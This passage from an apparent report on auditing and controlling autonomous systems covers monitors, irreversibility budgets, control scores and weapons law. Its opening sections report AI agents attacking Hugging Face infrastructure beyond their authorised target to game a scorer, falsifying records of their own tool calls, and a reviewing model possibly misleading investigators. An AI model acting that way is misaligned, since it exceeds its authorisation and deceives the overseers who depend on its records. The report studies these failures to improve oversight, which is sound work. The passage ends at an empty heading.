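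METR studied the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Analysis software, which could give an agent several labels, labelled 97 as interested in the program that would score their work, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%, though METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

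The agents' conduct supports the conclusion about the group fairly well. Before the attack, most of their activity on the message board concerned ways to make the scorer accept cheating. The board's contents came from a separate storage system, so this evidence does not depend on the agents' written reasoning. METR also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity.

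The motives of individual agents are much less certain. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the text and had no time to check the labels in detail. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that Sol's analysis was deliberately misleading.

METR also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators could read what the model had written, but they could not remove a line from its instructions and see whether it would still have joined the attack.

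The record of actions also had defects. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times. Agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The falsifications METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

An inquiry into one vehicle would be easier in that investigators could read the whole trace themselves instead of trusting another model's summary. A trace of 3 million tokens is roughly 2.25 million words, which one person could read in about 150 hours at 250 words a minute.

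### Evidence of action and testimony about reasons

| Part of the trace | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Which orders and limits the agent received | Whether they affected its choice |
| Tool calls | Which commands the agent issued | Why it issued them |
| Tool results | What information came back | Whether that information was true |
| Reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | What caused the action |
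| Final report | What the model told its operators | Whether it left anything out |

Instructions, tool calls and tool results are evidence of what the agent did if a program outside its control recorded them. In the survey vehicle, the steering computer should log each command it receives, and a sensor should log the rudder's movement. A hash chain would not expose a falsified tool call, just as it would not expose a false sensor reading.

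An agent's reasoning and final report are testimony, but they can still be valuable, particularly when they count against the agent. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This makes it hard to argue that the limit was missing from its instructions or too vague to apply. A statement that the agent acted for safety's sake deserves less weight, because a model would be likely to write that whatever the cause.

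Investigators can test an agent's stated reasons by running it again with changed input. Suppose the survey agent writes that it turned because of the charted boundary, but investigators suspect that the old "moored" label caused the turn. They run the agent 20 times on the recorded text and 20 times with the label removed, because a language model may choose differently on each run. If it turns 18 times with the label and three times without it, the label mattered, even though the agent gave the boundary as its reason. As with any replay, they need the exact model, its settings and its full input.

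### Keeping reasoning readable without relying on it

Keeping agents' reasoning readable by people has good practical justification. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. In OpenAI's tests on Astra and Sol, monitors likewise did substantially better with the reasoning than with actions alone. Investigators can also use the reasoning to decide what to test first, which is very useful when a trace contains thousands of possible influences.

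Designers could accidentally lose the ability to oversee agents through their written reasoning. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper calling this kind of oversight valuable but "fragile". Astra uses a looped design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. OpenAI is confident that the looped design did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. But safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry standard on monitorability. A navy or space agency could put a similar requirement in its contracts, with a test for each new version of the model.

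Even with such a standard, a clear explanation could persuade an auditor to stop looking before anyone had tested the explanation. Summaries of the reasoning can also be missing. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of them were missing from long simulated cyber tasks, so an operator who stored only summaries might have had very little to examine.

Some decisions also leave little time to write. The survey vehicle began its turn two seconds after its planner recorded the contact. If its computer produced 20 tokens a second, the agent could write about 40 tokens before acting, enough for one or two sentences. Anything it added after the turn began would be a post-hoc explanation and should be labeled as one in the log.

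## Limits and scores that can be checked without a live link

Operators who cannot fully explain a machine's decisions can still restrict them. Five controls can run on board without a live link: an operating envelope, a monitor that checks each proposed action, a cap on irreversible actions, an expiry time on the machine's authority, and a safe state to fall back on. Each replaces a human judgement with something the machine can measure. A control fails if the measurement is wrong or if the danger comes from something it doesn't measure.

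### Limits that rely on the machine's own measurements

An operating envelope compares the machine's state with fixed limits. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) divides limits into hard ones, which a craft must never break, and soft ones, which it may break if it has no alternative. Designers need this distinction because limits can conflict. The survey vehicle in the earlier example had to stay at least 30 metres below the surface and at least 5 metres above the seabed. In water less than 35 metres deep, no depth satisfies both limits. A supervisor in contact with the vehicle could decide which limit to break, but if the vehicle will be out of contact, someone has to rank the limits before departure.

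The vehicle can check only its estimated position. Suppose its position error grows by one metre for every kilometre it travels. After nine days at 1.5 metres a second, it has travelled about 1,170 kilometres and could be more than a kilometre outside the survey area while logging a position inside it. Designers can shrink the permitted area as the possible error grows, but this leaves some seabed unsurveyed. Schiaparelli failed in a similar way, because its software acted on a badly wrong altitude.

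An envelope also covers only what people thought to limit. For example, the vehicle that followed a fishing boat for two hours broke none of its limits.

### Checking each action before the machine takes it

A runtime monitor is a program that sits between the decision-making software and the motors. It can test a command against a formula, such as a maximum speed, or predict where the command will lead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor for cars that projects the vehicle's movement and mission progress several steps ahead. If any step would be unsafe or make the mission impossible, the monitor rejects the command and substitutes a cautious one, such as slowing down in the lane.

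Some monitors instead hand control to a backup program, an arrangement engineers call Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup can be less capable than the main controller, as long as it keeps the machine safe and is simple enough for engineers to verify. This is especially useful when the main controller is a neural network, because people can trust the backup without having to explain the network.

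Other monitors filter commands, changing them only as much as the limits require. Hobbs and colleagues note that filtering requires access to low-level commands. A monitor that receives only waypoints cannot directly limit speed or torque, and tends to intervene unnecessarily.

A monitor's guarantee is only as good as its assumptions. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) gives the conditions for one such guarantee, which include an accurate model of how the craft moves, a known maximum disturbance and a verified backup. It also lists what a safe distance has to allow for during an approach. The invented figures below apply that list to an undersea vehicle moving at 2 metres a second towards an obstacle:

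| Allowance | Distance |
|---|---|
| Error in the sonar range | 25 m |
| Movement during 3 seconds of sensing and computing | 6 m |
| Error in following the commanded path | 4 m |
| Distance covered in a 15-second turn | 30 m |
| Total | 65 m |

The monitor therefore has to trigger a turn when the obstacle is 65 metres away. If a current that nobody allowed for pushes the vehicle forward at 1 metre a second, the vehicle will travel another 18 metres during those 18 seconds, and the monitor may trigger the turn too late even though it is working as designed.

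Hobbs and colleagues tested a neural network in orbit on a small satellite. The network had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached the target, the network correctly turned the sensor away, and after about 1,250 seconds it no longer met the pointing requirement. The researchers applied a "watchdog", a statistical model that predicts the network's performance from its internal activations, to the flight data. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the network stopped meeting the requirement. This result is promising but comes from a single event. The paper leaves the performance of its guardrails, which can override the network, to future work.

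A watchdog is less useful if all it does is alert a human. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents on this topic, the most common response to a violation was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing over control to one (20%). Neither works without a live link, so the warning has to trigger an action aboard the vehicle, such as switching to the backup or recording all the sensor data.

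### Counting actions that nobody can undo

A monitor that approves actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, for a company with a daily exposure limit of $250,000. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, with exposure averaging 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, exposure reached 48 times the limit. When the agents shared one running account, no run exceeded the limit.

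Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a simpler budget for military agents. Each action *a* gets an irreversibility score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores of everything it has done:

*I*(*t*) = Σ ι(*a*ⱼ)

When the total reaches the budget the commander has set, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. Suppose a patrol vehicle has a budget of 5. Taking a photograph adds nothing to the total, sending an acoustic message adds 0.2 because an adversary might hear it, and leaving a sensor on the seabed adds 0.5. The vehicle could send 25 messages or leave ten sensors before it had to pause.

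Someone has to choose those scores, and people may disagree about them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades 536 software tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. An action counts as exactly reversible only if a full record of the previous state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An acoustic message from a covert vehicle fails the last condition as soon as someone hears it. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi co-wrote the paper and had AI help, so these figures don't measure how often independent experts would agree, but they do show that the ratings depend heavily on assumptions.

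Setting scores too low is more dangerous than setting them too high. In Mohammadi's simulation, halving the scores of actions caused the company to exceed its limit in 32% of runs, and the account showed no sign of trouble. Quadrupling the scores blocked 95% of the proposed spending, which any operator would notice. Designers should therefore set scores high when in doubt.

A vehicle without a live link can't request more budget once it has used up its own. If designers refill the budget every day, the vehicle can keep working, but a budget of 5 a day permits a total of 150 over a 30-day month. If they never refill it, a few early actions may use it up and prevent more important ones later.

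Vehicles without a link can't safely share a budget either, because none can track how much the others have used. Sahoo's example gives eight drones a limit of 5 each and the group a limit of 25, so five drones could use up the group's limit while the other three kept drawing on it. If the drones had no link, designers would have to divide the 25 in advance, which gives each drone 3.125 if the shares are equal.

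### Authority that expires

Permission to act can expire at a set time, after which the machine must stop unless it has received a valid renewal. This limits how long a forgotten or captured machine can keep acting on old orders. The 1907 rule on free-floating mines was an early version of such a limit. Permissions can expire at different times. A vehicle might lose permission to follow contacts after a day and to survey after a month, but keep permission to return home as long as it has power.

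The vehicle needs only a clock to check whether its permission has expired, and a few seconds of drift hardly matter. A power failure that resets the clock is more serious, because the vehicle could then operate as if its mission had just begun. Designers can have the vehicle save the latest time in permanent memory and treat its permission as expired whenever the clock is uncertain. They also have to number the renewals, or an adversary could record an old one and play it back.

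An expiry time limits how long an order lasts but doesn't check whether the order still makes sense. If a war ends on day two, a 30-day permission remains valid for another 28 days. A shorter permission would reduce this risk but would also end more missions early for no good reason.

### When the safe state is dangerous

All of these controls need something for the machine to do when it reaches a limit. Satellites usually have a good option, because a satellite can turn its solar panels to the Sun, call the ground and wait while its orbit carries it along. A lander halfway through its descent cannot wait. For undersea vehicles, the right choice depends on where they are:

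| Safe state | What it offers | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Surface and signal | Operators can find the vehicle and give it orders | In hostile water, in a shipping lane or under ice |
| Return to base | Operators recover the vehicle and its log | When its position is uncertain, its battery is low or an adversary could follow it |
| Hold position | The vehicle stays in a known place | When currents are strong or the wait outlasts the battery |
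| Power down | The vehicle stops acting and saves energy | When it could drift into traffic, sink or miss a renewal |

Surfacing in hostile water could give an adversary the vehicle, its software and its log. If a vehicle surfaces whenever it has been out of contact for a day, an adversary can force it to surface by jamming its link for a day. Sahoo calls this kind of attack "denial-of-governance" and suggests keeping thresholds secret and varying them at random. That makes it harder to predict when the vehicle will surface, but an adversary who keeps jamming would still succeed. It would be better to choose a safe state that an adversary has no reason to want, such as leaving the area underwater.

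The vehicle also has to head for a safe state early enough to reach it. If its recovery area is 54 kilometres away and it travels at 1.5 metres a second, it needs ten hours to get there. With twelve hours of battery left, it has at most two hours to spare. The monitor should therefore treat the energy needed to reach a safe state as a separate limit. Designers can load a list of safe states for each area and phase of the mission, though a vehicle that has lost track of its position may pick the wrong one.

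### Sahoo's Control Quality Score

Sahoo wrote *The Controllability Trap* in March 2026, while a fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. It argues that military planners should treat human control as something that rises and falls during a mission instead of something a system either has or lacks. The proposal measures control in six ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Metric | Calculation | Alert below |
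|---|---|---|
| *n*₁, interpretation | 1 minus the average gap between what operators meant by their instructions and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| *n*₂, correction impact | Change in behaviour after a correction, divided by the intended change and compared with a target | 0.6 |
| *n*₃, agreement of beliefs | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, as a share of the maximum allowed | 0.6 |
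| *n*₄, irreversibility budget | Share of the budget still unspent | 0.3 |
| *n*₅, freshness of contact | 1 minus the time since the last contact, as a share of the maximum allowed | 0.5 |
| *n*₆, swarm coherence | Share of agents that answer test commands correctly and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

CQS(*t*) = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

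Taking the minimum prevents good results from hiding a bad one. If five metrics stood at 1.0 and one at 0.1, the average would be 0.85, which looks healthy, but the score would be 0.1. The score then determines how much the agent may do:

| Score | Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more frequent check-ins and test commands |
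| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Take only reversible actions, with the irreversibility budget frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Protect itself and hold position; anything else needs explicit permission |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down, as planned in advance |

A separate part of the system enforces these levels, so the agent cannot get around them by arguing. This is sensible, and designers could do the same in a vehicle by running the enforcement program on its own processor.

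Nobody has tested the score on a real system. Sahoo illustrates it with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes an adversary feeds them false sensor data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, but one of them shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The score drops to 0.58, a level that restricts the drones to reversible actions. The commander resets the drone's beliefs, and by minute 45 the score is back to 0.86.

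The example uses inconsistent targets, which shows how much the result depends on calibration. At the start, a correction impact of 0.92 gives a metric of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. When the impact falls to 0.4, the metric is 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With the original target, the score would have been 0.4, on the border of minimal autonomy. Sahoo acknowledges that all six metrics need calibration against real data.

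The thresholds also conflict with the irreversibility budget. Once an agent has used more than 40% of its budget, its *n*₄ is below 0.6, which restricts its autonomy and freezes the rest of the budget. The patrol vehicle with a budget of 5 would reach this point after ten acoustic messages. The alert for *n*₄ sounds only when the agent has used 70%, which it cannot reach unless a commander intervenes.

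### Applying the score to a silent vehicle

Every step of the drones' recovery required a commander in contact. A silent vehicle has no such person, and most of the metrics lose their meaning:

- **Interpretation:** Operators test this before departure. The vehicle can carry the result with it, but the number will not change if the vehicle later misunderstands an order.
- **Correction impact:** Nobody is sending corrections, so both the actual and the intended change are zero and the ratio is undefined.
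- **Agreement of beliefs:** The vehicle knows its own confidence but not the operator's current view.
- **Swarm coherence:** The vehicle can check only peers that it can hear, and covert vehicles may not transmit at all.

Designers could record the operator's beliefs before departure and compare the vehicle's beliefs with them. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 5% chance of meeting a submarine, and the classifier then reports one with a confidence of 0.91. The gap is 0.86, so if the maximum allowed gap is 1, *n*₃ falls to 0.14 and the vehicle enters its safe state. This would have stopped the vehicle from following the fishing boat, but it would also stop it from following a real submarine, and a patrol vehicle is useful because it can find things its operators did not expect.

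Only the irreversibility budget and the time since contact can always be computed aboard, so the designers have to decide how to score the other metrics when they are missing. If missing metrics count as 0, the vehicle enters its safe state as soon as it loses contact. If they count as 1 or keep their last values, the score will not reflect any decline in them.

Time since contact would then often determine the score, and its effect depends almost entirely on a limit for which Sahoo gives no value. With a limit of 24 hours, restriction begins after 9.6 hours and the safe state after 19.2. With a limit of 30 days, the vehicle can operate normally for almost six days without contact and doesn't enter the safe state until day 24. The vehicle could behave identically in both cases. A separate rule restricts an agent to reversible actions when it misses a scheduled check-in, but that rule wouldn't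 apply during a mission planned to go a month without contact, because no check-ins would be scheduled.

The fishing-boat case shows a gap in the remaining two metrics. If following a ship uses none of the irreversibility budget and the last contact was recent, the score stays in the normal range for the whole two hours. On a silent vehicle, Sahoo's proposal is reduced to two counters that gradually limit the vehicle's freedom to act. This is useful and gentler than a single cut-off, but the counters measure time without contact and use of the irreversibility budget, not how well people control the vehicle.

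### Scoring the completeness of a log

An auditor can also score the evidence a machine leaves. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tests for robots that includes an audit completeness score. The score measures whether the record shows who requested an action, who carried it out, which rule the system checked, and whether a person reviewed or overrode the decision.

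In the worked example, a kitchen robot cannot find a mug and may not open a cabinet without approval. One robot opens it anyway and completes its task, but its completeness score is 0.6 because its record doesn't show whether the action was allowed. A second robot asks a supervisor, receives approval after 1.2 seconds and scores 1.0. Without a link to the supervisor, the second robot would have had to leave the cabinet shut. The example names only one missing item, and a simple proportion can't give 0.6 with one item missing, so the score must involve some weighting that the example leaves out.

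Qin and colleagues then ran four planning programs through 125 simulated household scenarios. One had added checks on permissions and a program to record them. The 25 scenarios on unauthorised actions produced these averages:

| Planner | Audit completeness | Share of actions that were unauthorised | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With added checks | 1.000 | 0% | 84% |
| Chooses actions it is likely to be able to perform | 0.000 | 4.7% | 100% |
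| Aims only to complete the task | 0.000 | 34.1% | 100% |
| Writes its own control code | 0.000 | 34.1% | 100% |

The completeness scores mainly confirm that one planner had a recorder for these decisions and the others did not. The perfect score is a little puzzling, because about a fifth of the scenarios contained a dilemma, and one of the three kinds of dilemma was a deliberate gap in the log. Either none of those gaps fell among these 25 scenarios, or the score missed them. The drawback of the added checks is clearer. Across all 125 scenarios, the planner that had them completed 69.6% of its tasks, while the others completed 88% to 89.6%. Qin and colleagues say that nobody has shown that good results on their benchmark predict good conduct in the real world.

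A simple version would work for the survey vehicle. Its decision record has nine fields, so a record without the options and software versions would score 7 out of 9, or 78%. Investigators may need those two fields to find the cause, so the score can make the record look more useful than it is. An average over the whole log can mislead even more. If three of a day's 2,880 records are missing, the log is 99.9% complete, but the missing records may cover the collision. Auditors should score the important decisions separately and name the missing fields. They also have to check separately whether the entries are true.

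### What trials without a failure can show

Designers often support a control by reporting that it never failed in testing. If a vehicle's failure rate is *p*, its chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%, so testers who see no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper bound.

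| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Mohammadi uses a slightly more cautious two-sided interval, which gives an upper bound of 1.3% for the 300 runs in which the shared budget held. Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of basic simulations before their satellite test, but only ten tests with the flight processor and eight with flight hardware. Even if all eight hardware tests had been flawless trials of the final design, they could not have ruled out a failure rate of 31%. The processor tests were still worthwhile because they exposed an error in the pointing commands.

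A bound of 1% may still allow many failures. If a vehicle fails on 1% of its missions, a fleet that completes 100 missions has a 63% chance of at least one failure. If each trial is a single decision, the same rate would allow 864 failures among the 86,400 decisions of a 30-day mission. One vehicle would need almost 25 years to complete 300 missions of that length, so designers have to rely on shorter trials and simulations.

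The trials also have to be independent. If testers run ten repetitions in each of 30 locations, and the location largely determines the result, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The upper bound is then nearly 10%. Testers who change the classifier after trial 200 have only 100 trials of the new version.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the mission. The Remote Agent's deadlock, for example, had never occurred in ground tests. An adversary deliberately breaks this assumption by searching for the rare input that causes a failure. Testers can search too, and Hobbs and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to look for weaknesses in their network. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't sample normal mission conditions, so its results cannot go into the formula.

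Designers may combine controls to reach very low failure rates. If a planner proposes a dangerous manoeuvre in 1% of encounters and the monitor fails 1% of the time, a dangerous manoeuvre gets through once in 10,000 encounters, provided the monitor is no more likely to fail when the planner does. If both rely on the same depth sensor, one false reading can mislead both, and the combined rate could be close to 1%. Testers therefore have to run the planner and monitor together, with sensor faults that could affect both.

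## What weapons rules require, and whether a record can provide accountability

The civil recording rules described earlier do not apply to military machines. An armed vehicle is subject to the laws of war, as all weapons are, and to its own government's policy. The laws of war do not require a weapon to keep a decision log. Pentagon policy calls for auditable technology but does not mention a log. A bill in the US Senate would require records of each attack. In Geneva, states removed traceability and explainability from a draft agreement on autonomous weapons in September 2026.

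### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect in January 2023 and replaced a 2012 edition. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Its central rule is that people must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so officers can exercise that judgment when they send the weapon out.

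Only one line of the department's weapons rules deals with auditing and explanation. It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", consistent with the harm that an unintended attack or an intruder could cause. This requirement covers the technology and its data, so a programme could arguably meet it with good design documents and no record of any particular attack. Someone on the department's staff must be able to explain the weapon, but the requirement doesn't entitle anyone outside the department to that explanation.

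The directive's principle of traceability similarly calls for relevant staff to understand the technology and how engineers developed it, and for methods, data sources and design documents to be open to audit. That is not enough to trace one torpedo back to a sonar recording, a classifier version and an approving officer. The directive's closest provision to a log is a requirement to collect system data after initial operational testing, as the Pentagon's testing director decides. Lugo and Davis likewise found that the acquisition guidance did not clearly require anyone to keep a model's history.

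If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from an operator. A submerged vehicle cannot get more input, so it would have to break off. But it must first detect a problem, and it would not detect one if its classifier mistook a cargo ship for a frigate with high confidence.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. The exemptions mainly cover defensive weapons that an operator supervises, so they would not cover a vehicle that hunts ships while out of contact. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The provision on auditing and explanation still applies after a waiver because it is in another part of the directive, but the weapon skips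 the review in which senior officials would have checked that it followed the department's AI principles, including traceability.

The directive does not apply to mines. The US Navy classed the Captor, the moored torpedo described in the first section, as a mine, so a weapon like it would be exempt, but an armed vehicle that moved while hunting by sound would be covered. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

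### What the HALO Act would add

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would turn much of the directive into law and add to it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Armed Services. That committee also drafts the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation act, so parts of the bill could become law through the 2027 act without passing separately.

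| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|
| Records of attacks | None required | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review |
| Logging | None required | Secure logging for traceability, which officials check before fielding |
| Explanation | By relevant personnel | By relevant personnel with clearance, "to the greatest extent possible" |
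| Accountable person | Everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care | One designated commander for each attack or class of attacks |
| Lost communications | No specific rule on selecting targets | An uncrewed weapon may not engage targets that no operator selected beforehand |
| Incidents | No central register | A central repository of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour |
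| Urgent need | Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review | No equivalent waiver |

The duty to keep records comes close to requiring the decision log described earlier, but the bill does not define "decision logic". For a planner that follows written rules, the term could mean the options, how the planner scored them and the limits that excluded them. For a neural network, a contractor might hand over either the score and the threshold or several gigabytes of weights, and claim to have complied in both cases. The record is meant to let people review compliance, which takes less information than finding out why a network gave the wrong answer.

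The rule on lost communications could determine whether a navy may use an uncrewed undersea vehicle to hunt ships, and its wording is ambiguous. It bars an uncrewed weapon from selecting and engaging individual targets, groups, classes or types of target "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". On a strict reading, the operator must have selected the particular ship. But the mention of classes and types suggests that an operator could select one class of enemy frigate before departure and leave the vehicle to find the ships. The classifier would then determine what counted as a frigate, the step where a mistake is most likely. The 2012 edition of the directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, but it didn't mention classes or types. The 2023 edition dropped that rule.

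Lawyers could also argue about whether a vehicle that goes silent on purpose has "lost" communications. That argument may be irrelevant, because another clause of the U.S. Senate bill would require every weapon the bill covers to give operators real-time or near-real-time feedback on its status and the quality of the data it relies on. A vehicle on a 30-day silent patrol can't provide that feedback.

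The Pentagon's testing director would run the incident repository. Congress would receive a detailed report twice a year on critical incidents, including any that killed civilians. A separate annual report would list gaps in the department's infrastructure for traceability, auditability and forensics, which suggests the drafters doubt that this infrastructure is adequate.

Like the directive, the bill exempts mines and unarmed platforms from its main requirements. It also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. A network of seabed microphones that recognised a ship and passed its position to a torpedo might therefore not have to record how it recognised the ship, even if the torpedo's makers had to log the launch.

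### Traceability and explainability in the Geneva drafts

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so any state can block any proposed wording.

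A November 2024 draft called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, a briefing by the campaign group Article 36. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), omitted those four terms. It called for states to make sure people understood a weapon's capabilities and limits through testing, simulation and training, all of which happen before the weapon departs. It also required states to maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that might have broken the laws of war, but it did not require weapons to keep the records that investigators would need.

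All four words were back in the draft report of July 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. It argued that the words, together with a paragraph prohibiting the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit, helped put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

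At the last session, which began on 31 August, delegates disagreed over the terms predictability, traceability and explainability. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia's delegate objected that nobody had explained what the terms meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. Pakistan's delegate replied that the terms connected two other parts of the text. The delegate argued that people can judge a weapon's effects beforehand only if they can predict its behaviour, and that they cannot establish individual accountability or investigate properly afterwards unless the weapon is traceable and explainable.

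A later exchange in another United Nations transcript confirms that Russia had a point about the definitions. The British delegate said that "traceable", in technical use, means that an AI system's life cycle, data and decision logic can be reconstructed, and that it generally doesn't refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. She suggested mentioning only explainability. An investigator needs both kinds of tracing, to find faulty training data and to identify the officer who approved the mission. A text that uses "traceable" without defining it might provide for only one of them.

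Other delegates looked for a compromise. Australia proposed asking for "adequately" predictable and explainable weapons, and Singapore supported such a qualifier. The United Kingdom wanted a weapon's behaviour to be explainable to the people deciding on its development and use. Mexico and Peru wanted to keep traceability and explainability. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability, which its delegate called common sense.

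The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later confirmed in a United Nations transcript. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version contains none of the four words. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Its judgement of motives is partisan, but the deletion is consistent with objections delegates raised that week. The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

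Its description of an autonomous weapon creates a separate problem for auditors. Earlier drafts required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that one sensor in a network may find a target, another component may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change with circumstances. Investigators of such an attack would need logs with synchronized timestamps from every component that took part.

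### The two-year mandate of November 2026

States then had to decide at the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference what to do with the report. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria and five other countries also proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

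They did not succeed. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

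The dispute is mainly about whether existing law is enough. The United States and Russia argue that it is, according to a Reuters report from March carried by ThePrint. Türkiye accepted the September report but said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. On the other side, 76 states had said by September that they supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them are parties to the treaty. They make up about 55% of its 128 parties, which would be enough in a vote but not under a consensus rule. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

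The new mandate gives states a chance to put traceability and explainability back. Judging by the transcripts, that would probably take definitions, which Russia asked for, and a standard weaker than full explainability, which several governments that liked the idea wanted.

### Minefield records

States have already accepted a duty to keep records of weapons they leave unattended. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, a state that stops watching its anchored mines must warn shipowners and other governments of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. When the war ends, it must tell its former enemy where it laid anchored mines off that country's coast.

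The rules for mines on land, set out in Amended Protocol II of 1996, are much more exact. The protocol is part of the convention under which the current Geneva talks are held. For mines that soldiers lay by hand, the record must include the minefield's position relative to at least two reference points, its estimated dimensions, the type and number of mines, the type of fuse, their working life, and the date and time of laying. After active hostilities end, each side must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General its records of areas it no longer controls. While the forces of one side are in the other's territory, either side may withhold this information as far as its security requires.

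This is a useful model because it lists the record's fields, specifies who receives it and limits how long a state can keep it secret. States accepted these requirements even though the recipient might be a recent enemy. A similar technical annex listing the contents of a decision record could meet part of Russia's objection to undefined terms.

A minefield record shows where the mines are so that people can avoid or remove them, but it does not explain why a mine exploded under a particular lorry. That explanation is rarely needed, because a pressure fuse works the same way every time. A state could publish a submerged vehicle's patrol area and target types after a war and still leave an attack unexplained. The 1996 protocol also excludes anti-ship mines at sea, so its detailed recording duty does not cover even the older weapon most similar to the submerged vehicle.

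A court can hold a state responsible without any such record. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It concluded in 1949 that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

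### An attack on the wrong ship

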